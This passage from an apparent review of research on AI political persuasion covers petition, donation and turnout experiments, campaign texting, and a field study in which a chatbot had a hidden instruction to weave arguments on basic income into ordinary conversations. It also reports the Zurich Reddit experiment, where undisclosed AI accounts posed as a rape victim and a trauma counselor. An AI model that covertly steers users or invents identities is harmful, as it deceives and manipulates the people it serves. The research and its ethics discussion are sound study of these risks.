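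Even so, the worst strategy added 16 signatures per hundred people. For a campaign collecting signatures, getting people to talk with the chatbot probably matters more than which strategy the chatbot uses.

### Changing minds and moving supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain these results with an old distinction in political science between persuasion and mobilization. Information can persuade someone who is undecided or opposed, but a person who already agrees needs a different kind of motivation to act.

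Suppose Maria gives a petition to protect trees the highest possible rating but has never signed it. More facts about trees can't raise her rating, but a chatbot might still get her to sign without changing her opinion. It might help her plan exactly when and how she will sign, which psychologists call implementation intentions. Or it might lead her from agreeing that trees matter to promising to do something about it, which is known as commitment escalation. In the 2026 experiment, these two strategies raised signing by 21.2 and 20.6 points, respectively.

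To look for this pattern, the researchers separated people who already supported their petition from everyone else. The effects on attitudes were concentrated among non-supporters, while the effects on signing were concentrated among existing supporters. Supporters have less room to move up a seven-point scale, which could produce part of this pattern, but a further check suggested that this was not the explanation. The analysis was exploratory, so the two-route account is plausible but still needs a test designed for it.

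If a chatbot persuades someone to switch their vote from the rival to the candidate it promotes, the margin changes by two, because the rival loses a vote and the candidate gains one. If it instead gets a supporter to vote who would have stayed at home, the margin changes by one. Getting supporters to vote may be much easier, though, and a survey of attitudes would miss every vote gained this way.

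### Giving money, and giving again

Signing a petition requires only an e-mail address. The last of the four studies in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders measured donations instead. After a typed conversation, each of 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children and keep the rest. Some had talked with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, some with one of 18 professional canvassers, and some with an AI that discussed something unrelated. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The researchers told the persuading AI to present concrete facts about what individual donations achieve.

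Compared with the control group, the AI raised giving by 21.3 percent of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 percent of the bonus, or about 7 pence. People who talked with the AI were 6 percentage points more likely to donate than people who talked with a canvasser, and the donors among them also gave more.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the participants who returned a new £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation. The difference between the two was 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval of −2.2 to 5.0, so most of the AI's original lead of nearly 15 pence had gone. A small lasting effect compared with no appeal is harder to rule out, because the control group had only 341 people even in the original study. The follow-up was not preregistered.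 In the researchers' other studies, a small part of the AI's effect on attitudes lasted for months.

This fading may not matter much to a charity, which keeps donations even if donors later change their minds. Campaigns can sometimes limit the effect of fading too, by having a chatbot persuade supporters to request a postal ballot during the conversation, or by holding the conversation on election day, when persuasion has only a few hours to wear off.

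### How far is a signature from a vote?

Signatures and donations are better evidence than ratings, because participants who signed accepted e-mails they might not want, and those who donated gave up money they could have kept. These actions show that an AI conversation can change behavior, but they are weaker evidence about how people vote.

The participants acted within minutes, on the same device, with the case for acting fresh in their minds. Voting usually means remembering days later, finding the polling place and perhaps standing in line, all unpaid. Participants had also only just received the £1, and giving 20 pence of it could be a cheap way to please a researcher or a friendly chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the acts as low-cost and say the effects may differ for candidate choice. Some of the petitions, such as those for protecting trees and for the care of disabled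 children, have few committed opponents. In an election, the chatbot would compete with party loyalty and with a rival making the opposite case.

Studies of AI voter guides measure outcomes closer to voting, although these chatbots inform voters rather than argue for a side. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports an experiment with 2,474 people in California and Texas, in which an AI guide increased people's stated intention to vote compared with using their preferred source of election information. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 Californians either the official voter guide or a chatbot that drew on it, then questioned them again after the November 2024 election. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions about ballot measures, but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted. The two results don't contradict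 each other, because the comparison groups differed. Both also rely on what people told researchers, and some people who don't vote say that they did.

### Turnout is public, but the vote is secret

In the United States, election officials record who voted in each election. Researchers can match those records to the people in an experiment instead of relying on them to report whether they voted. This also lets researchers include people who would never answer a survey.

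Katherine Haenschen, a political scientist at Northeastern University, and her colleagues used this method for the 2018 midterm elections. Their trial covered about 7.1 million people, some of whom received text messages about voting and some of whom received none (Northeastern Global News, *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*, 2026). The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 voters per thousand. Texts that only encouraged early voting led people to vote sooner but did not raise turnout, so a campaign that counted only early ballots would have wrongly concluded that they had. Kling and Stratmann found an effect of similar size for automated calls in 2014. The calls added three votes for every thousand people called.

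These effects are far smaller than the effect on petitions, partly because they are intent-to-treat effects, which include people who never read the text or heard the call. They also concern a harder act in ordinary life, and no chatbot experiment has yet shown how much of the petition effect would remain for such an act.

Official records do not show whom people voted for. Vote Forward's *Wisconsin Supreme Court 2023* estimated that one of the group's letter-writing campaigns raised turnout by 0.6 percentage points, but the study's design could not show whether the letters changed anyone's choice of candidate. The two main ways to measure that are to ask voters afterward, which brings back the problems of who agrees to answer and whether they answer honestly, or to assign whole precincts, the small areas in which officials count votes, to treatment or control and compare the published totals.

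J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* describes a trial in the 2006 Texas Republican primary of a recorded phone message in which Governor Rick Perry endorsed Don Willett, a candidate for the state's supreme court. The researchers randomly chose half of 1,597 precincts, and the campaign called the identified Republican households there. They then used precinct totals to compare Willett's vote share with and without the calls. In other precincts they randomized individual households instead, which is enough to measure turnout because each person's participation is on record. The calls reached 85 percent of the targeted voters, mostly through answering machines, but had no significant effect on turnout or on Willett's margin.

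Precinct vote totals don't depend on people reporting their votes truthfully, but they dilute the effect of persuasion. Suppose 1,000 people vote in a precinct, and a chatbot talks to 100 of them and wins over 5 who would have voted for the rival. The candidate's share rises by half a percentage point. Precincts differ by much more than that for reasons unrelated to the chatbot, so researchers need a great many precincts to detect the effect.

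### AI persuasion and turnout records

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned voters to a persuasive language model and then checked official records to see who voted. The closest precedent is *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020), which studied Resistbot, an older and simpler political chatbot that reminded its users to vote and told them where and when. The reminder raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. These people already used a political chatbot, and the message didn't try to change their minds, so we can't infer from this result how a conversation with a modern AI would affect an undecided stranger.

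CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns using AI agents to text voters before the November midterms, sometimes to change their minds. Earlier in the year, a group supporting Chris Taylor for Wisconsin's supreme court hired the company Convos to message more than a million voters. The messages led to more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*. Taylor won easily, but without a randomly chosen group of voters who received no messages for comparison, her victory is no evidence that the chatbot helped.

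Even a powerful chatbot would have a small effect on turnout at that reply rate. If 10,000 of a million people had a conversation, and each conversation raised the chance of voting by 5 percentage points, the campaign would gain 500 voters. That would raise turnout among everyone it messaged by 0.05 percentage points, one-fifth of the effect of the ordinary texts in 2018. A trial would need a comparison group that received ordinary texts, because the AI's opening message could remind people to vote even if they never replied. The companies that run these campaigns could collect the necessary data, but vendors told NPR that their clients were not keen on going public (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*).

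## How much does AI persuade when people use it for their own purposes?

In May 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began adding claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to its answers on unrelated subjects, including baseball, which made it obvious that something had gone wrong. A company that wanted to influence its users could do so less noticeably by having its chatbot argue for a policy only when a conversation was already close to the subject. Unlike a campaign, it wouldn't have to get strangers to answer a text message, because its users already come back for help with things like dinner plans and spreadsheets. Velez and colleagues designed their eight-week experiment to measure how much this kind of persuasion would change people's views.

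### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

Outside researchers can't rewrite the instructions that OpenAI or Google gives its chatbot, so the team built its own platform. It could search the web, read uploaded files, hold spoken conversations and run on a phone. It used the model DeepSeek V3.2 by default, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5 for harder tasks. People who already used another chatbot could provide a file describing their preferences, so the new assistant had some information about them from the start.

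Velez and colleagues e-mailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do small tasks on the platform, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that they would get used to it. The chatbot in a survey experiment is unfamiliar to participants, and people may give more weight to an assistant they know. Average trust in the platform rose slightly during the four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

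In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active participants into three groups. For 1,422 people, they added a confidential instruction to the assistant. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one openly persuasive conversation inside the final survey, as in a typical survey experiment. Until that conversation, the last two groups had received the same treatment, so the researchers combined them when measuring the effect of the confidential instruction. In every group, 81 percent completed the final survey.

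The hidden instruction concerned universal basic income. Participants had already told the researchers their views on the policy, and the assistant took the opposite side, arguing against it with 903 people and for it with 519. (The few neutral participants got a side at random.) When a conversation was about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the assistant was supposed to mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for the assigned side. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if the subject didn't fit. A second AI model checked whether each mention seemed natural, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced.

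Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected people to be easy to persuade about it. American politicians seldom discuss it, so few voters have firm views, and it is relevant to many everyday conversations about work and money. AI companies also have a plausible reason to promote it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chairs a nonprofit that studies guaranteed incomes as a response to jobs lost to AI. An AI company seems more likely to steer its users on basic income than on abortion, where it has no obvious stake.

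### How often the subject came up

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the hidden-instruction group to encounter the arguments, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics story at the top of each user's daily news digest and added suggested questions about money and the economy to the home page. By the end, the assistant had mentioned basic income to 60 percent of the group. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken 11 more weeks.

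All three groups got the same changes, so the randomized comparison between them is still fair. But the 60 percent figure is not a good estimate of what would happen on an ordinary chatbot. The earlier figure of one-third is closer, but even that came from people who earned $4 for every week they held at least ten conversations.

The assistant mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. Participants had about 65 conversations each and wrote something that gave the assistant an opening in about 18 of them. The assistant used only 11 percent of these openings, as expected from an instruction to be restrained. A company willing to use every opening could have raised the subject about nine times as often, but its users would probably have started to question why it kept coming up.

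The researchers had tested the instruction beforehand by replaying messages that participants sent during the first four weeks. In the last of these tests, the assistant raised basic income in 30 percent of conversations when instructed to argue for the policy and 23 percent when instructed to argue against it. The tests greatly overstated how often the hidden instruction would take effect. The actual rate was 3.4 percent, possibly because the paid tasks in those first four weeks had included looking up economic data.

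Participants averaged 3.0 conversations mentioning basic income when the assistant favored it and 1.8 when the assistant opposed it, even though the two versions of the instruction differed only in which side the assistant took. Arguments against the policy were harder to fit in naturally, and they often began by granting its benefits. The assistant would have had even fewer openings to discuss subjects such as immigration and abortion, which came up in 0.3 percent and 0.04 percent of conversations on the platform, compared with 1.8 percent for economic problems.

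### Eight weeks against one conversation

The researchers measured attitudes with three questions about guaranteed incomes. The table compares the two kinds of persuasion, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Hidden arguments over eight weeks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
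| Change in attitude, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |
| Typical number of words in sentences naming basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The effect of the hidden arguments is borderline statistically significant. It passed the test Velez and colleagues had preregistered, which was for movement in one direction only. The change in support for the monthly payment could easily be zero.

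The hidden arguments look about a tenth as effective as the open conversation on the attitude scale and about a twentieth as effective on the question about the monthly payment. That difference is probably noise, because a tenth of the open conversation's 21-point effect on the payment question would be 2.1 points, well inside the interval for the hidden arguments. "About a tenth" is the safer summary because the attitude scale uses three questions and records small changes.

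The researchers also asked one of the three questions every week during the experiment. They detected no effect in any of the seven surveys, and no clear upward trend to suggest that the effect of repeated arguments builds up over time.

### Why rarity explains only part of the gap

The obvious explanation is that many people never received the hidden arguments. The complier effect, worked out earlier as 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, adjusts for this. (The 51 percent is lower than the 60 percent above partly because a bare mention of basic income doesn't count as arguing the assigned side.)

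If the hidden arguments had worked as well on the people they reached as the open conversation did, the effect of assignment would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was 0.034, about a fifth of that. Low exposure can therefore explain the fall from 0.36 to 0.18, but something else must explain the rest.

The division assumes that the instruction affected attitudes only through conversations in which the assistant argued its side. If hedged mentions also persuaded people a little, the true complier effect is smaller than 0.07. The estimate is imprecise, but even the top of its confidence interval, 0.136, is less than half the effect of the open conversation.

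Part of the remaining gap probably comes from how little the assistant said. Two sentences about basic income in a chat about rent are a much weaker argument than a whole conversation on the subject, and the survey experiments described earlier found that long, fact-filled conversations persuade best.

Time may matter as well. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect minutes after it ended, while a hidden argument could be several weeks old by the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before that survey. Among them, the effect of assignment was 0.099 standard deviations and the complier effect 0.14, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. This suggests that people forgot much of what they had read, but the evidence is only tentative because the researchers found the pattern after the fact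 and people chose when to talk about money.

### Did more arguments persuade more?

Velez and colleagues replayed each participant's conversations from before the experiment through the persuasive assistant and recorded how often it raised basic income. This let them predict how often the assistant would raise it with each person, including people in the comparison groups. Comparing people who actually received many hidden arguments with people who received few would be misleading, because someone who often talks about wages may differ in other ways.

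In the hidden-instruction group, people with more predicted openings did have more persuasive conversations. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78. But the effect on attitudes was no larger for people with more predicted openings.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Averaged over everyone in the group, the effect was about 0.03 standard deviations per persuasive conversation. If one more conversation added another 0.03, the experiment would probably have missed it, because the margin of error for the whole sample is about that large. The analysis does rule out each extra conversation having as large an effect as the open one. It can't show whether twenty hidden arguments would persuade more than two, because hardly anyone received twenty.

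The social media test, which the researchers ran during the habituation period, helps separate the weakness of the instruction from the weakness of its delivery. The assistant again had a hidden instruction, but this time the researchers paid people to bring up the subject. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, so the same platform could persuade people covertly once they were discussing the right topic. Nine weeks after the researchers removed the instruction, the effect had fallen to 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. For most of that time, however, people who had talked with the favorable assistant remained somewhat less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful.

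For basic income, the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks after the first because the effect of the hidden arguments was so small. So nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 21-point effect would have lasted.

### What users noticed

Even these restrained arguments made people somewhat more suspicious. People in the hidden-instruction group rated the platform 0.13 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them, and 0.12 higher on feeling biased, than people who had the ordinary assistant. The open conversation raised these ratings by 1.55 and 1.28 standard deviations.

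Hiding the persuasion therefore cut both suspicion and the change in attitudes to about a tenth. The comparison is rough because participants were rating two different assistants, but it gives no sign that a company could keep most of the persuasive effect while avoiding most of the suspicion.

Participants in the hidden-instruction group were also less willing to recommend the platform or to keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations each. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that could discourage companies from using hidden instructions. The only evidence for that cost is what participants said they planned to do. The group trusted the platform as much as other participants did and sent about as many messages during the eight weeks. But participants were paid each week, which gave them a reason to continue, so we can't tell from the message counts whether paying customers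 would have left.

A chatbot that argues harder might give worse answers. The researchers took 437 messages that the assistant had answered with a hidden argument, and generated the replies that an openly persuasive assistant would have given. They scored both with a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reply with the hidden argument scored higher in 67 percent of all pairs, and in 80 percent of those where the openly persuasive reply brought up basic income.

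Companies would also risk being caught by outsiders. A hidden instruction has an effect only if it changes what the chatbot writes, so an auditor who regularly sends the same questions could notice when the answers begin to lean one way.

### Would a real attempt do better or worse?

Several features of the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers paid people to use the assistant often and changed the platform to make economic topics more common. They also chose an issue, basic income, on which opinions are easy to move. Politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so party loyalty gave voters little reason to resist. Velez and colleagues expect a smaller effect on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election.

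The assistant's instruction also limited it to one short argument per conversation, and the researchers did nothing else to make it persuasive. A company could train its model to persuade, which made a clear difference in the 707-issue study, or have it draw on biased sources when it searches the web. A company would also have years to build trust, while the experiment allowed four weeks before the arguments began. Participants knew they were in a study, and the consent form said they might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users.

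The participants were unusual too. The researchers randomized fewer than one in a thousand of the voters they had invited. About 52 percent of participants were registered Democrats and 83 percent had voted in 2024, compared with 39 percent and 72 percent of all registered voters in the three states. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the measured effect.

Because of these limits, 0.034 is the effect of one cautious attempt on one issue, and a bolder attempt could exceed it. The comparison within the study should generalize best. Voters randomly assigned to an arranged conversation moved a great deal, while those randomly assigned an assistant that had to fit the arguments into ordinary chats hardly moved.

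### Secret comments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who did not know they were in an experiment. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) summarizes their study of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts posted replies without disclosing that an AI had written them.

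The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the AI was given only the post. For personalized replies, it was also given another model's estimates of the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their history on the site. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. In each case, the software drafted 16 replies, and a model chose the best through a knockout tournament.

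Personalized replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, generic replies 17 percent, and replies from the model trained on successful comments 9 percent. Human replies earned one about 3 percent of the time. The study's design doesn't support concluding from these rates that AI was six times as persuasive as people.

Only the comparisons among the three kinds of AI reply were randomized, and their results agree with those of the survey experiments. Personalization added little or nothing, as in the 707-issue study, and imitating persuasive texts didn't help there either.

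The comparison with people is much weaker, because the human replies were whatever forum members had written. The software had also skipped posts that required knowledge of recent events, so the AI and the humans weren't answering the same set of posts. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers adjusted for how soon each reply appeared. They also compared the AI with individual users, and its personalized replies outperformed 99 percent of them. Neither step can correct for differences that the researchers didn't measure.

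A more serious problem is that every post in the experiment got an AI reply. Suppose Tom posts an opinion he already half doubts and is ready to give a delta to the first person who makes a good point. The AI replies after fifteen minutes and gets the delta. If a human member would have changed his mind with the same point that evening, the AI made no difference to whether he changed it, but its delta rate still counts him as a success. To measure the effect, the researchers would have had to randomly choose some posts to get no AI reply and compare the share of posters in each group who gave a delta to anyone.

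The researchers also discarded posts that had since been deleted, which reduced their sample from 1,061 to 478. If posters who disliked the AI's reply deleted their posts more often, the delta rates are too high. People who post on this forum have asked for counterarguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than people who come across an argument while reading about something else. The study is good evidence that AI can get unpaid people to concede publicly in an ordinary setting, but it gives no estimate of how many people changed their minds who would not have done so without the AI.

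### False identities and the ethics dispute

The AI could also invent a personal identity, an advantage that most survey experiments don't allow. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzed 1,532 of the AI's comments, which Reddit allowed the forum's moderators to release, and found that the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43 percent of them. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others.

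These inventions make the results harder to interpret. A poster may have given a delta because the argument was good or because it seemed to come from someone who had lived through the problem. The released archive doesn't label comments by experimental condition, so Jaidka and Ahmed couldn't separate the conditions.

The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, and complained to the university. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that the question was important enough to justify going ahead, and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but refused to block publication because it judged the risks minimal and the findings valuable. Casey Fiesler, who studies information science at the University of Colorado,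 called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen." Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers' draft was soon no longer public.

People can agree to take part in an experiment only if they know about it, but knowing may put them on their guard, as it may have done with Velez and colleagues' participants. One of the moderators told Retraction Watch that the forum was happy to help researchers who asked first, and researchers could disclose only part of the design. Members could, for example, agree that AI replies might appear at some point during the year without learning which replies they were. Such a study could also leave some posts without an AI reply, which would fix the main flaw in the Zurich design.

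### Campaigns that text voters

Political campaigns are now using AI to converse with voters who never signed up for a study. CBS News describes Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who opposed AI but used it to text voters before the November 2026 election. Campaigns could learn a great deal by randomizing whom they contact, but the figures published so far are mostly counts of messages and replies.

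The 2026 Wisconsin Supreme Court race, mentioned above, is the best-documented case. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) adds that the campaign group, Defend Our Courts, texted people it had identified as undecided. By the group's count, about 0.9 percent of them replied. Deseret News (2026) gives similar figures, but the numbers in both reports appear to come from the people who ran the program, so they are not independent measurements.

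Comparing voters who replied with voters who didn't would not make up for the missing comparison group. Someone who answers a political text from an unknown number probably cares more about the election than someone who deletes it, and would have been more likely to vote anyway.

The technology may also differ from the chatbots in survey experiments. Tom Carroll, a founder of the vendor Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that its assistant relied only on material from Defend Our Courts. That would reduce the risk of false claims but might leave the assistant with fewer facts to answer a voter's unexpected objection.

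Reply rates and conversation lengths vary between vendors. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that 5 to 10 percent of people respond to the company's texts, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. If those figures are right, between 0.5 and 2 percent of the people a campaign contacts have the kind of extended conversation that survey experiments study.

NPR also reports that a human almost always writes the first message and the AI takes over when somebody replies. This would make a useful trial fairly simple. When a voter replied, software could randomly assign the conversation to the AI or to a human volunteer. The campaign could then compare the two groups' turnout records and their answers to a later survey. The comparison would include only voters who replied, so the 90 percent or more who ignored the text wouldn't dilute the result.

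Such a trial would compare the AI with a volunteer only among people who reply, so it would miss harm among everyone else. A woman in Ohio told NPR that she got up to five political texts a day and found them extremely annoying. A campaign could lose votes this way, and its conversation logs wouldn't show it. To measure the loss, the campaign would have to choose at random who received a text at all. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion gives people no choice about exposure, and so leaves out whether they consider this kind of contact legitimate.

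No campaign trial appears to have been published, and the closest study in progress is academic. University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomized field experiment on WhatsApp, Brazil's main messaging service, during the country's October 2026 elections. People who distrust electoral institutions have a short conversation with an AI that uses techniques such as motivational interviewing, in which the listener helps people examine their own reasons. The researchers plan to measure conspiracy beliefs and trust in democratic processes. The results could show whether AI conversations work on an everyday messaging service, although trusting elections is different from choosing a candidate.

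## Why do effects found in surveys shrink outside them?

In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland pointed out that two kinds of research on persuasion disagreed. In experiments, a third to a half of the audience often changed its opinion, but surveys that followed voters through real campaigns found that only a few people did. Hovland argued in *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change* that both could be right. Experimenters had captive audiences, often students in a classroom, and asked for their opinions soon after the message. They also tended to choose subjects on which people had no firm views. A real campaign's audience, however, chooses whether to listen, and many of those who do already agree.

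### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller, in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), divides persuasion into two steps, which Chen and colleagues also use in their framework for chatbots. A person first has to come across a message and take it in, and then has to accept it. People who follow politics closely are more likely to hear an argument but less likely to accept it, because they also know the replies. As a result, the people with few replies ready seldom hear the argument.

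The table applies this idea to an invented electorate with three groups of equal size.

| Interest in politics | Receive the message | Accept it, if they receive it | Persuaded in ordinary life | Persuaded in a survey experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Medium | 50% | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| High | 90% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Everyone | 50% | – | 8.2% | 28.3% |

A survey experiment delivers the message to everyone, so it finds an effect more than three times as large as the one in ordinary life, even though people are no easier to persuade. It would also lead a campaign to target the wrong voters, because the least interested people look the most persuadable in the survey, while most of the people persuaded in ordinary life are moderately interested.

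### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

Outside a survey, people usually receive a chatbot's argument only if they bring up the subject. About half of US adults use chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily (Pew Research Center, 2026), but far fewer use them for elections.

Three surveys asked people about this directly. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues questioned 2,499 British voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). Luxton, Frelin and colleagues ran a survey in the week before the 2026 Scottish election (*From chatbots to the ballotbox*, 2026). The news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) covers a survey of 5,273 Americans in October 2026.

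Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, counted conversations rather than people. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzes 250,000 conversations from one week in late September, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day.

| Use of chatbots | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Researching politics before the 2024 UK election | Up to 13% of eligible voters | Luettgau and colleagues |
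| Help in deciding how to vote, Scotland, 2026 | 7% of respondents | Luxton and colleagues |
| Information about the 2026 US elections | 8% of adults | *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* |
| Elections or voting, late September 2026 | 0.51% of US Claude conversations | Anthropic |
| Asking whom or what to vote for, same week | 0.01% of US Claude conversations | Anthropic |
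| Elections or voting, Election Day 2026 | More than 5% of US Claude conversations | Anthropic |

The small shares of conversations about voting are compatible with the much larger shares of people who have them. Suppose a user has 100 conversations in the two months before an election, and each has a 0.51 percent chance of being about voting. The chance that at least one is about voting is 1 − 0.9949¹⁰⁰, or 40 percent. A few users probably account for many of these conversations, so fewer than 40 percent of users would have one. The American survey suggests that about one chatbot user in six uses chatbots for election information, if half of adults use chatbots and 8 percent of all adults use them for this purpose.

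All these figures depend on what researchers count as politics. In the British survey, 32 percent of the 1,024 chatbot users said they had used one to research current affairs or political issues, which gives the 13 percent in the table. When people in the same survey were asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, only 9 percent named chatbots, while 54 percent named television. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about half a percent of US conversations with Claude, close to the share for home furnishing. Anthropic's figure is higher, at 5.75 percent, probably because its count includes anything that touches on public policy or social issues.

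Even conversations about politics rarely resemble those in survey experiments, where a chatbot may argue for one side for a quarter of an hour. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that seeking information, writing and working on documents made up 89.5 percent of users' requests in political exchanges. According to Free Systems, only 3 percent of political conversations on Claude ended in advice or a recommendation. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to the council about parking, for example, is talking about politics without hearing a long argument for one side.

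The September figure would still be a poor guide to a whole campaign, because use may be heavier at the times and in the contests where persuasion is easiest. On Election Day, when persuasion has the least time to fade, the share of conversations about elections or voting was about ten times as high. Anthropic also found that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about their options in those contests, so they have fewer existing opinions for a chatbot's answer to overcome.

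Many people would have to change their habits before a chatbot could reach them with a political argument. In April 2026, 56 percent of the 1,000 American adults surveyed for Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) said they never used chatbots to learn about politics, and 63 percent were uncomfortable with using one to help choose a candidate.

### Attention and the strength of the dose

A paid participant gives the chatbot several minutes of attention, and researchers often remove people who don't. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand excluded 312 of 2,361 recruits from their first study and 144 of 1,555 from their second because they failed attention or bot checks. Removing them makes sense when testing whether a warning works, but inattentive people also vote. Outside a survey, a user may read the reply while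 cooking or skip to the line with the answer.

Direct evidence on how much attention matters is scarce, partly because people tend to read more carefully when they know someone is watching. The closest older evidence is Jerit, Barabas and Clifford's *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects* (2013). They ran both kinds of experiment over the same period, so changes in the news could not explain a difference between the results. Velez and colleagues cite the paper, along with Hovland's article, as evidence that experiments find larger effects than appear in the real world. Laboratories differ from homes in other ways too, so attention may explain only part of the gap.

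People are also exposed to less persuasion when they direct the conversation. In a trial with 1,711 participants, Luettgau and colleagues asked people to research subjects such as immigration and climate change with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a randomly chosen side in some conversations and to agree with the user in others, and gave it ordinary instructions in the rest. The special instructions made no detectable difference to which true and false statements people believed.

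That result suggests that people looking for facts may be hard to persuade, though the analysis could have missed an effect. The persuasive version of the model argued for a view with some participants and against it with others. If it persuaded both groups, their shifts would partly cancel out in an analysis that measured only whether people came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones. A clearer test would measure how far each person moved toward the side the model argued for.

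### Who joins a paid panel

People who join a research panel have agreed to answer questions on a screen for money, so they may be more willing than most to hold a long typed conversation and consider the arguments in it. This could explain why the same policy argument had a larger effect on Prolific participants than on voters whom Velez and colleagues recruited by e-mail. The two tests also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the panel.

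A panel's makeup affects the result only if different kinds of people respond differently, and for some messages they hardly do. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small* (2020), tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. On average, an advertisement changed a candidate's favorability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. The effects were similarly small inside and outside the battleground states, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents, so a panel with too many Democrats would have produced nearly the same averages.

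Chatbots' effects may be less uniform across people. Claude did better when it argued the liberal side, possibly because the conservatives in the sample were easier to persuade. If so, the wrong mix of liberals and conservatives in a panel could make the estimated effect wrong by several points.

### Old loyalties and rival arguments

The advertising experiments were themselves surveys. Participants had to watch the advertisement and gave their opinion soon afterward, yet their views barely changed. Almost everyone already had an opinion of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and even a message that reaches everyone can have little effect when views are firm.

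Effects are even smaller in field experiments on campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on how contact and advertising affect Americans' choice of candidate, and found an average effect of zero. They then ran nine new experiments, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average effect was again zero.

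Suppose a canvasser visits Daniel in October of an election year. He has voted for the same party for twenty years, and both campaigns have been advertising for months. He has probably already heard the canvasser's best argument. If not, he will hear the other side's answer before he votes. In a survey experiment, he would give his opinion minutes after the argument, before anyone could answer it.

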